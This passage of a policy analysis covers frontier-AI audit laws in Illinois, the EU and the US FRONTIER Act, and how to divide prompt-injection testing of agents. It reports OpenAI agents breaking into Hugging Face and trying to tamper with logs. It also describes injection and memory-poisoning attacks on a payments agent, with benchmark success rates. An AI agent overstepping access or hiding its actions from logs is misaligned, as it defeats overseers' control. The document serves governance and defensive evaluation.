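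All three are about catastrophes, which Illinois defines using the same casualty and damage thresholds as the draft Great American AI Act. The company that sells the invoice agent has no duties under them. The developer of the underlying model probably does, but those duties would not require it to find out whether a forged bill can fool the agent.

The audit that Illinois requires has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Akerman says neither of those states has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Employees may provide some of that verification. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, California lets staff who work on these risks sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a problem. But a state that relies on employees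 will learn only about problems that they notice and are willing to report.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the theft of model weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. California's definition is almost the same. If a criminal group copied the weights, the developer could therefore stay silent until someone was hurt, when a warning would be much less useful.

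Losing control of a model also counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so under the Illinois wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to tamper with logs, so lawyers could dispute whether the break-in met that condition.

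### What Illinois will audit

SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in early July. From 1 January 2028, the law requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year.

The developer chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but it doesn't need a licence or a state official's approval. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier AI. A developer could therefore meet the law's requirements by hiring a lenient firm with little experience of engaging such experts.

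The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks. This is narrower than "safety audits of frontier AI models", which is how Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes these audits. If a framework promises to test each model's hacking skill with 50 exercises, the auditor would check that the developer ran all 50 and that a named manager reviewed the results. The auditor would not have to assess whether the exercises were good.

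An ambitious auditor might read its task more broadly. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance could ask for the evidence behind a claim that a model can't write a computer worm. If that evidence was weak, the auditor might want to test the model. The developer could object that the law gives auditors access to "materials" and does not mention models or staff. The developer may also require the auditor to read those materials on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking.

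The auditor gives its report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The audit section doesn't require the developer to give officials an unredacted report, although the Illinois General Assembly evidently expected officials to hold some, because it exempted unredacted reports from the state's freedom of information law.

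A developer can decline a repair that the auditor recommends, but it can't ignore its own framework. A developer that promised never to release a model above a certain level of hacking skill would break the law by releasing one. It could instead rewrite the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, an audit might cost at least as much as the first fine for skipping it. Embarrassment would probably deter a well-known developer more than either fine.

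### Europe's duties and powers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it, and report serious incidents. The Act lets the developer do the evaluation itself.

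The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign, is more demanding. Signatories name the kinds of attackers they intend to keep away from the weights, including insiders, and test whether their defences work. They report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt. They also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already evaluated, or they searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. Because the field has only a few hundred specialists, developers may use the second exception often.

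Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the code binds only its signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company can cite the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but only a harmonised standard would create a presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has deleted the European Commission's power to extend a code to companies that haven't signed it.

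The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer complies, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, several hundred times the Illinois fine.

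Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.

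The AI Office has had its strongest powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will enforce the Act. Schwab and colleagues cite the researcher Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. An order to withdraw an American company's best model would anger Washington and many European customers. The office may therefore prefer to demand documents and negotiate fixes, which would be hard for outsiders to see.

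### The FRONTIER Act

In the United States, the main proposal for a national law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who also wrote the draft Great American AI Act, introduced it with four other members on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face break-in. As of early September, LegiScan listed no further action.

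The bill defines a "large" frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years. Such a developer would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The federal auditor would have a right of access to staff, systems and documents. It would check only whether the developer complied with its own framework, so it couldn't use the ban on misleading statements to ask broader questions, as an Illinois auditor might.

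The bill's rules on incidents are better. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to its weights and any loss of control, even if no one was injured. If the developer redacts a report, it would have to send the government the full version.

"Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a verifier licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which is harder than checking whether the developer follows its own rules. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the report first.

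The developer would still choose its verifier. As in the earlier draft, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The bill adds an exception for a verifier that had identified the failure and recommended an adequate repair that the developer didn't carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to recommend too many repairs, which is probably better than too few.

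If a verifier found that a model was about to take over hospital networks, the verifier would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, under a provisional order lasting up to 45 days or a final order lasting up to 90. Renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

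This procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been in place when the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, the company would have received a written finding, a hearing and an expiry date for the restriction. But an official could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason.

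For dangers that are serious but not imminent, the bill leaves much to the discretion of the under secretary, who must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Those rules will determine whether most findings lead to any action.

### Pre-emption and the state audits

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this provision targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

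This is narrower than the sponsors' first plan, the June draft that Kelley (2026) described in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Whitford (2026) reports in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the sponsors changed the draft after critics called it too broad.

The federal bill would leave some companies that Illinois covers without a required audit. Suppose a developer earned $600 million last year and has spent $700 million on AI over three years, some of it on a model above the computing threshold. Illinois would require an audit. The federal bill would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, and it would stop Illinois from requiring one. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would need an audit under the federal bill but not under Illinois law. The federal test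 seems better at identifying the companies most likely to build dangerous models, but states could not require audits of the rest.

The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so in a few years a dangerous model might need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Only Congress could then extend the law to cover it.

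Some states have also begun to regulate auditors. California enacted two measures in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One has a state agency convene working groups on standards for verifiers, and the other creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering audits. Virginia told a commission to study licensing and may consider a bill in early 2027. These measures might survive federal preemption, because the federal summary refers to obligations on developers, while a register places them on auditors. If they did, an audit firm could need both a federal licence and registration in California.

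Supporters of the bill want a single set of rules. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, contrasts the bill's "clear, uniform" standards with a patchwork of fifty state laws. Dozens of different audits would waste the time of scarce specialists, but so far three states have passed very similar laws, and only one of them requires an audit.

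Illinois law also avoids duplication without pre-emption. The state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law whose requirements for incident reports and outside audits are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the federal law then counts as complying with the Illinois one, and a developer that breaks the federal law also breaks state law. If Congress passed a strict enough audit requirement, Illinois could accept those audits, and if Congress later weakened it, the state's duty would apply again.

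Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal pre-emption move since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. That argument is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, since Congress can override state law in areas it has the power to regulate. A better objection is that the bill could leave a gap in required audits, because federal audits would begin up to a year after it became law. If it passed in October 2027, it could cancel the Illinois audits due from January 2028 and leave developers without a required audit until autumn 2028.

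### Twenty countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with models built abroad by companies they can't license or tax. Schwab and colleagues call the more influential of these jurisdictions AI middle powers, and studied twenty of them: the European Union, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and experts on each jurisdiction checked the findings.

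The study found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions it covered. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. These groups overlap because some provisions allow either.

Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. The study is inconsistent about South Korea, since its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Either way, a developer that sells in all twenty jurisdictions has very few legal duties to test its model, and is usually allowed to do the testing itself.

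The counts measure how much governments have written about evaluation, not how much evaluation takes place. The researchers generally recorded one provision per section, so a long guidance document adds more to the count than a short statute. For example, New South Wales accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 provisions. The researchers also chose the sample deliberately rather than at random, and they warn against generalising from it.

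Most of the provisions specify a type of test but not what counts as passing. Safety testing is the most common type, with 21 provisions. Human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, appears only twice. Eleven jurisdictions have a government evaluation body, but only the EU's has enforcement powers.

Some of the strictest duties come from regulators that have little to do with AI. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A bank in Abu Dhabi would therefore need such a review to use the invoices agent, and the seller would have to cooperate or lose the customer. Japan's government similarly requires suppliers to pass tests before it will buy their AI. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry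 guidance to mean "obey". Some rules that look weak on paper may therefore work well, but studying the texts alone can't show which ones do.

### Accepting another country's result

It would be wasteful for twenty governments to test the same model, and most of them couldn't do it well. Kenya, for example, might reasonably want to rely on British results. The case for doing so depends partly on whether two institutes would get the same result from the same test.

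Government testers have studied this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results considerably. In a second exercise, in early 2025, testers compared safeguards in ten languages and found that they worked better in some than in others.

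The third exercise, also in 2025, tested agents. Testers from eight countries and the European Commission took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants cared more about learning how to test agents than about the models' scores. This was sensible, because an agent's score depends on choices that a test of simple questions doesn't involve, such as which tools the agent gets, how many steps it may take and when the tester stops it.

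The number of attempts an institute allows can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will probably report that the model failed, while one that allows ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model is safe, even though both institutes tested it honestly. AISI avoided this problem with Claude Mythos Preview by reporting how many of the model's ten attempts succeeded, so readers in other countries can interpret the result for themselves.

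A country that wants to use a foreign institute's result should find out which version of the model was tested, the state of its safeguards, the tools, the number of attempts and the method of scoring. It should also repeat a small sample of the tests. If the British institute reports a score of 30% and the Kenyan one gets 28% on the same tasks, Kenya can be more confident in the rest of the British results. If the Kenyan institute gets 5%, someone has made a mistake or the two set-ups differ in a way that nobody recorded.

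A reliable result from one country may not apply in another. A model's ability to find flaws in common software is much the same in London and Nairobi, so Kenya could generally accept a British measurement of it. But whether the invoices agent recognises a forged bill depends on the local language, the local payment system and how local suppliers write their bills. A Kenyan buyer would therefore need a local test, and someone who reads Kiswahili to check the automated scoring.

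Recognition across borders also depends on trust in the tester. Accreditation bodies already recognise one another's laboratories, which helps show that a tester is competent, but it does less to show that a government with an interest in the outcome is impartial. Other countries could use CAISI's published comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones because it described the benchmarks. They would have much less reason to accept a statement, without details, that a classified American test had found a Chinese model dangerous or an American one safe.

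Chemical regulation offers a useful precedent. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. Companies don't have to repeat the same tests, and each government still decides how much risk to accept and whether to allow the chemical. AI institutes could do the same with measurements of attack skill, which remain valid across borders. However, they don't yet have settled test methods, and AI models change much faster than chemicals.

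Illinois has written a version of this idea into law, but its rule on equivalent audits covers only federal requirements. A developer that had just undergone a thorough outside evaluation under the European code would still need a separate audit for Illinois, though the auditor could save some work by using the European findings as evidence. It would make sense for the state to extend the rule to equally strict foreign regimes.

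### Should the law require evaluation?

Developers can stop voluntary evaluation whenever they want, as the British institute found when Anthropic declined to submit a model. The companies that signed the White House accord could withdraw just as easily.

Market pressure is a poor substitute for law because the victims of a security failure may not be customers. If criminals use a stolen model to shut down a hospital, the patients had no say in how well the developer protected the weights. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that spends four weeks on outside tests may lose business to a rival that does none, even if both would prefer a rule that made everyone wait.

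The cost of mandatory evaluation, which critics often raise first, is small for the companies these laws cover. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost the smallest developer subject to the Illinois requirement about 0.1% of its revenue. If ten governments each required their own $1 million audit, the total would be 2% of that developer's revenue, and the audits would use a great deal of its staff's time. This is a good reason for governments to accept one another's audits and to exempt small companies, but a weak reason to require no audit at all.

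Box-ticking is harder to dismiss, because a law like the one in Illinois may encourage it. The auditor checks whether a developer has kept its promises, and the state can fine it for breaking them, so the safest response for the developer is to promise less. An auditor can find plenty to criticise under a framework that says "we will run 50 hacking exercises and delay release if the model solves 30", but almost nothing under one that says "we will consider cyber risks as appropriate". Developers have to publish their frameworks, so journalists and customers can see which ones are vague, but few will probably read them closely.

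The FRONTIER Act would address this problem better. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the largest developers' verifiers would judge whether the safeguards were good enough. But this would rely much more on the verifiers' judgement, which raises the objection that the science isn't ready.

The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. The FRONTIER Act keeps the earlier draft's test, in which a verifier weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure either very precisely. A law could also do harm by requiring a test that turns out to be bad, or by giving the public false confidence in a model that passed.

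These objections are strong against a law that automatically bans any model above a certain score, but much weaker against one that requires developers to give outsiders access. An auditor can already check who may copy the weights, whether the company ran the tests it described, and whether it reported its incidents. For less settled questions, such as whether a model would deceive its users, the law can require an evaluator to examine the model and publish the findings and their uncertainty, without setting a pass mark. Such evaluations would also help the science mature, because researchers could compare evaluators' findings with what the model did after release.

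The duty to act on a result needs more caution, since a mistaken order could keep a useful model off the market for months. The FRONTIER Act proposes temporary orders with a written reason and a right of appeal, which limit the damage from a false alarm. The law could also require less evidence for small, reversible steps. A single credible report of a hijacking method might be enough to require the developer to fix the vulnerability within two weeks, but withdrawing a model that millions of people use should normally require a second team to reproduce the finding.

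## Dividing the work when the system is an agent

The laws that require evaluation mostly bind the developers of models, but criminals will send forged invoices to an agent built on a model. A developer can test the model behind the invoices agent thoroughly and publish the score honestly. Another company then writes the agent's instructions, gives it a memory, and connects it to a mail program and a bank. The customer decides how much the agent may pay without a signature. The developer's test covered none of these choices, and any of them can change soon after the test.

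### One model, several agents

Researchers can measure how much such choices matter by keeping the model the same and changing the agent around it. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put one language model, GLM-5.2, into six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot. They gave the agents 23 programming tasks, planted malicious instructions in the material the agents would read, and ran 2,500 trials with various security settings on or off.

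Checks for harmful effects found one 95.6% of the time when the agents could act without asking, compared with 29.2% when they had to ask for approval first. Another AI model stood in for the human approver, so the study doesn't show how well a busy manager would do. But requiring approval, a setting the customer often controls, can make a large difference to how often agents cause harm.

Some protections reduce useful work much more than others. Cutting the agents off from the network reduced successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but also reduced the share of useful work completed by 24.5 percentage points. A list of permitted commands reduced successful attacks by 48.1 percentage points and useful work by only 1.5. Cutting off the invoices agent's network would protect it, but it couldn't do its job without access to the bank. A list of approved accounts is more like the list of permitted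 commands, since it would restrict the agent without disconnecting it.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models in a simple agent that types commands into a computer, and hid malicious instructions in the files and program output it would read. They then replayed successful attacks in Claude Code or Codex CLI, using the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 replays (about 22%) succeeded.

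Part of that drop may be due to chance, since an attack that works once can fail the next time even against the same agent. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition, at least half worked again on the same Claude and GPT models, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a fall to 22%. The study also can't show that commercial agents are safer overall, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't replay the attacks that had failed on the simple agent, and some of those might have worked on the commercial ones.

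An agent's security also depends on what it reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks addressed directly to the model. A developer that tests its model only in a chat window could therefore badly underestimate the risk to an agent that reads email from strangers.

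When an agent has memory, an attack can take effect weeks later. A forged email in March might lead an invoices agent to record that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent might then pay the thief in April. A test that starts every trial with an empty memory would miss this. Adding a second agent that releases payments whenever the invoices agent reports a manager's signature creates another risk, because an attacker who hijacks the invoices agent can then trigger payments by reporting a false signature.

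John Flynn, a security executive at Google DeepMind, said at a 2025 conference that his team's rankings of models by resistance to attack didn't always match the risk once the models were inside applications, according to ITPro's *There needs to be an order of magnitude more effort*. An agent can also be safer than its model. Daniel Rohrer of Nvidia told the same conference that a general-purpose model is meant to do thousands of things, but he may need only one and can restrict the model to that.

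### Who tests what

Five parties are involved in the invoices agent, and each can test something the others can't test as easily. The tool providers are the companies that provide the mail program and the bank connection.

| Party | What it should test | What evidence it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often hidden instructions mislead the model, with several kinds of tools; how well the model can attack other systems | Results for each version, with the settings used |
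| Agent builder | The complete agent against forged bills, with its defences on; whether it splits bills to avoid a signature | The agent's instructions and settings, test logs, a dated list of changes |
| Tool provider | Whether the tool enforces its limits, however a request reaches it | Records of accepted and refused requests |
| Deploying company | The agent with its own suppliers, payment limits and approval rules | Payment records, signatures, a history of permissions |
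| Outside evaluator | New attacks on the complete agent; a sample of everyone else's tests | Its private attacks and full results |

An agent may be unsafe even if each of its parts passes its own test. Suppose the bank connection pays only accounts on an approved list, and its provider has confirmed that the rule works. The company then connects its supplier database, which also works as designed, so that the agent can correct addresses. But the bank connection takes its approved list from that database, so a forged email can now get the agent to add a thief's account and pay it. Zhu and colleagues found similar gaps in coding agents, where restricting one command or tool could leave another way to perform the forbidden action.

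Someone therefore has to be responsible for testing the complete agent. If the agent is a finished product, that should be the builder, which knows how the parts fit together and can spread the cost of testing over many customers. A company that assembles its own agent on a rented model takes on the builder's duties. Every small customer can't reasonably be expected to invent attacks on a language model, but any customer can submit a bill from an unlisted account and another for $12,000, and check how the agent handles them.

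The builder also has to tell customers which protections are on. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 coding agents. They confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 of the 400 cases, but in 109 of those the user has to switch it on. For products whose code isn't public, they couldn't settle 53% of the cases from the available material, compared with 16% for open products. An outside evaluator of a closed product therefore needs the builder's help even to find out which mechanisms there are to test.

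After a theft, the builder may blame the customer's settings while the customer blames the builder. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a case in which several agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, and scattered logs make it hard to tell which agent caused the error. It recommends keeping a unified log of interactions between agents and preventing agents from writing to the logs. It makes sense for the deploying company to hold that log, since its money is at stake. But the builder should keep its own dated record of the agent's version and settings, so that neither side can change the account of what happened on its own.

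### When to test again

An evaluator's result describes the agent as it was on the day of the test. The Australian Signals Directorate advises testing agents under changes in their tools, models and access to resources. Following this advice requires whoever changes the agent to tell the people who repeat the test.

| Change | Who knows first | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Model developer | The builder repeats all its tests, and the outside evaluator repeats a sample |
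| New instructions or memory | Agent builder | The builder repeats its tests, including attacks that take several days |
| New or updated tool | Tool provider or deploying company | The builder tests the tool and every route from it to a payment |
| Wider permission | Deploying company | The company tests the new limit, and the builder tests any new way to move money |
| Another agent connected | Deploying company | The builders test the two agents together |
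| New method of attack | Anyone | The builder tries it within days, even though the agent hasn't changed |

*INFUSE* suggests that even a small change to an agent's instructions can matter. Adding an explicit warning about injected instructions reduced the average success rate of a set of particularly effective attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. The warning also reduced task completion by 16.9 points for one model, Gemma 3 12B. A builder that shortens the instructions to save money could therefore remove a protection without noticing.

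Widening an agent's permissions calls for a different check. If the company raises the agent's limit from $5,000 to $50,000, forged bills are no more likely to fool it, so the builder has little reason to repeat all the forged-bill tests. But each forgery that succeeds could now cost ten times as much, so the company needs to decide whether the failure rate it accepted at the old limit is still acceptable.

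This division of work fails if the developer can replace the model without telling anyone. A builder should rent a fixed version of the model, under a contract that requires the developer to give notice before withdrawing it. Urgent repairs need an exception, because a known vulnerability shouldn't stay open for a month while everyone repeats their tests. The builder could install the repair, run a short test the same day and finish the rest within a week. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative could help by agreeing a common format for these notices.

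### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the builder sends the agent 300 different hostile emails, and none succeeds. Let p be the chance that any one such email succeeds. If the trials are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, and smaller when p is higher. The builder can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 1%. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

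An attack success rate of 1% would leave an agent that reads a public mailbox poorly protected. If 1,000 hostile emails arrive, at least one will almost certainly succeed, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

If the company wants the chance of any success among those 1,000 emails to be below 5%, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ must be more than 0.95, so p must be below about 0.005%, or one in 19,500. To show that with 95% confidence, the builder needs about 58,000 trials without a failure (the n at which (1 − p)ⁿ is 5%), or 58 for every hostile email the company expects.

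Writing 58,000 different attacks is much harder than finding the computing time to run them. Zhu and colleagues' 2,500 trials took about 589 hours of agent time, or 14 minutes each. At that pace, 58,000 trials would take almost 13,700 hours, but computers can run many trials at once, and reading a bill should take less time than a programming task. If the builder writes only 580 emails and sends each one 100 times, the trials aren't independent, because an email that fools the agent once will probably fool it again. The builder would learn little about how the agent would handle a new email.

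The company can get better protection from a rule in the bank connection that blocks payments to any account not on an approved list. With that rule, even if a hostile email fools the model, the model usually can't send money to a thief. The builder still has to test for harm the rule allows, such as paying a real supplier twice, and test any way of changing the list.

### Choosing the attacks

These calculations apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, so whoever chooses the attacks largely decides the result. Dziemian and colleagues collected attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models to fool, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but more than 10% of those that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

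Suppose the invoices agent runs on a model as resistant as Opus 4.5. A builder who sends it 300 attacks collected from a weak model may see no successes and report a rate below 1%. An evaluator who sends it 300 attacks collected from a strong model may see more than 30 successes, a rate above 10%. Both counts would be correct, but a customer who saw only the percentages would think one was wrong.

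The builder therefore shouldn't be the only one to choose the attacks used to produce a result it advertises. An outside evaluator should choose most of them, keep some private and replace them regularly. The deploying company can contribute forged bills it has received, which show what local criminals do. The evaluator should also let skilled people study this agent and adapt their attacks to its replies. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on their results, so a low-budget team with an old list of attacks may miss what a good attacker would find.

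An evaluator can also make an agent look less secure than it is. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks from a selected set succeeded against most models nearly every time within ten tries, but ordinary criminals may send much cruder messages. A useful report would give separate failure rates for common fraud and determined attackers, and the source of each set of attacks.

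The length of a trial also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the main *INFUSE* results, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as resistance, because a spending limit cut its runs short. A customer who sees a low rate should ask whether the agent resisted the attacks or its runs ended early.

### The advice of six cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies published guidance on 1 May 2026 that begins to divide the work. The advice on designing agents is mainly for developers, the advice on building them for developers and vendors, and the advice on deploying and running them for vendors and operators.

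The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying bills would probably not qualify. Under this advice, the invoices agent could read bills and prepare payments, but a person would have to approve any high-impact payment. The agencies want the system's designer or operator, never the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. They also want the system to check permissions at every request.

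The agencies write that gaps in current methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They also recommend testing throughout an agent's development. This is consistent, because a test can find faults without proving that none remain. But a seller that calls its agent "secure" because it passed a test is claiming more than the agencies think anyone can show.

The guidance is free to use, and the agencies do not sell agents. Its main weakness is that it is voluntary. It recommends regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges but does not specify who is qualified to do them or what should happen when a system does poorly. Where it addresses vendors and operators together, each could reasonably assume the other will do the work.

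Some of the advice is also hard for a customer to follow. The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning, for example, but Dziemian and colleagues note that developers of leading models usually don't show users the raw reasoning. The company that runs the invoices agent would need the builder or the developer to do this part of the monitoring.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

A certificate called AIUC-1 goes further than guidance because outsiders test the agent and audit the company behind it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Fieldguide (2026), which sells an AI platform to auditors, says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios and tests of the agent's behaviour at least every quarter.

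At least one certified product is similar to the invoices agent. BlackLine, which sells software for company finance departments, announced in November that it was the first agentic financial operations platform to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

SOC 2 is older and examines a company's controls instead. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the SOC 2 criteria as the framework that licensed accountants use to assess controls over an organisation's information systems. For the company that sells the invoices agent, an accountant might check who can change the agent's instructions, whether a manager approves each change, and how the company protects customers' data. A "Type 2" report covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, but even if they all did, the agent could still pay forged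 bills.

AICPA (the accountants' institute) and AIUC announced a combined service in October 2026 (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The combination makes sense because a test of the agent's behaviour goes out of date when the agent changes, and SOC 2 audits are well suited to examining how a company handles changes. An ordinary auditor could verify compliance with the retest table by taking a random sample of the year's new models, tools and permissions and checking that the builder ran the right tests after each one.

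A customer should still ask what evidence supports the certificate. KPMG (2026) reports that its own certified platform went through more than 900 technical tests, covering false statements, unsafe content, prompt injection and other risks. Even if all 900 had been independent prompt injections and none had succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.33% per attempt. At that rate, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of 1,000 hostile messages succeeded. Because the tests covered several risks, they provide weaker evidence than this about any one risk. They may still be very good at finding common faults.

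The division of work at AIUC is a more serious concern. According to the website of Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1, AIUC helps the client fix gaps and then runs the technical tests, after which Schellman carries out the audit. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice. But AIUC wrote the standard, helps clients meet it and tests whether they have. If AIUC's tests leave out an important attack, an auditor who relies on the results may not notice.

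AIUC also sells insurance for agents, according to Schellman's announcement of its accreditation. This could make its tests stricter, because an insurer loses money when an agent it has approved pays a thief. But that incentive works only if AIUC bears a large share of the losses. If another insurer pays most claims, or the policy excludes prompt injection, AIUC could earn more by certifying many agents than it would lose by certifying a few bad ones.

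arc42's *AIUC-1*, a page on a website about software quality, cautions that a single small company is behind the standard. That company can add a new attack in weeks, which a standards committee can't, but it also answers to fewer people. AIUC has a consortium of more than 60 security leaders, who include buyers with a reason to want strict tests. Schellman isn't the only auditor either, since the British standards body offers the certificate as well (BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). More auditors mean lower prices, and also more chances to find a lenient one.

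Desai, who runs Schellman, accepts that better methods can't guarantee credible results and that assessors must also show expertise and independence. A simple improvement would be for someone other than AIUC to run a random sample of the tests, using attacks AIUC hasn't seen. Certificates should also name the model version, tools, permissions and settings of the agent AIUC tested, so that customers can check whether they are buying the same one.

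### Periodic tests and live monitoring

Quarterly tests are frequent for auditing but infrequent for software. If the builder replaces the model at a random time, the next quarterly test will be about 45 days away on average. A company that receives ten hostile emails a day would get about 450 before anyone tested the new version. The builder can also prepare the agent for tests the builder has seen before.

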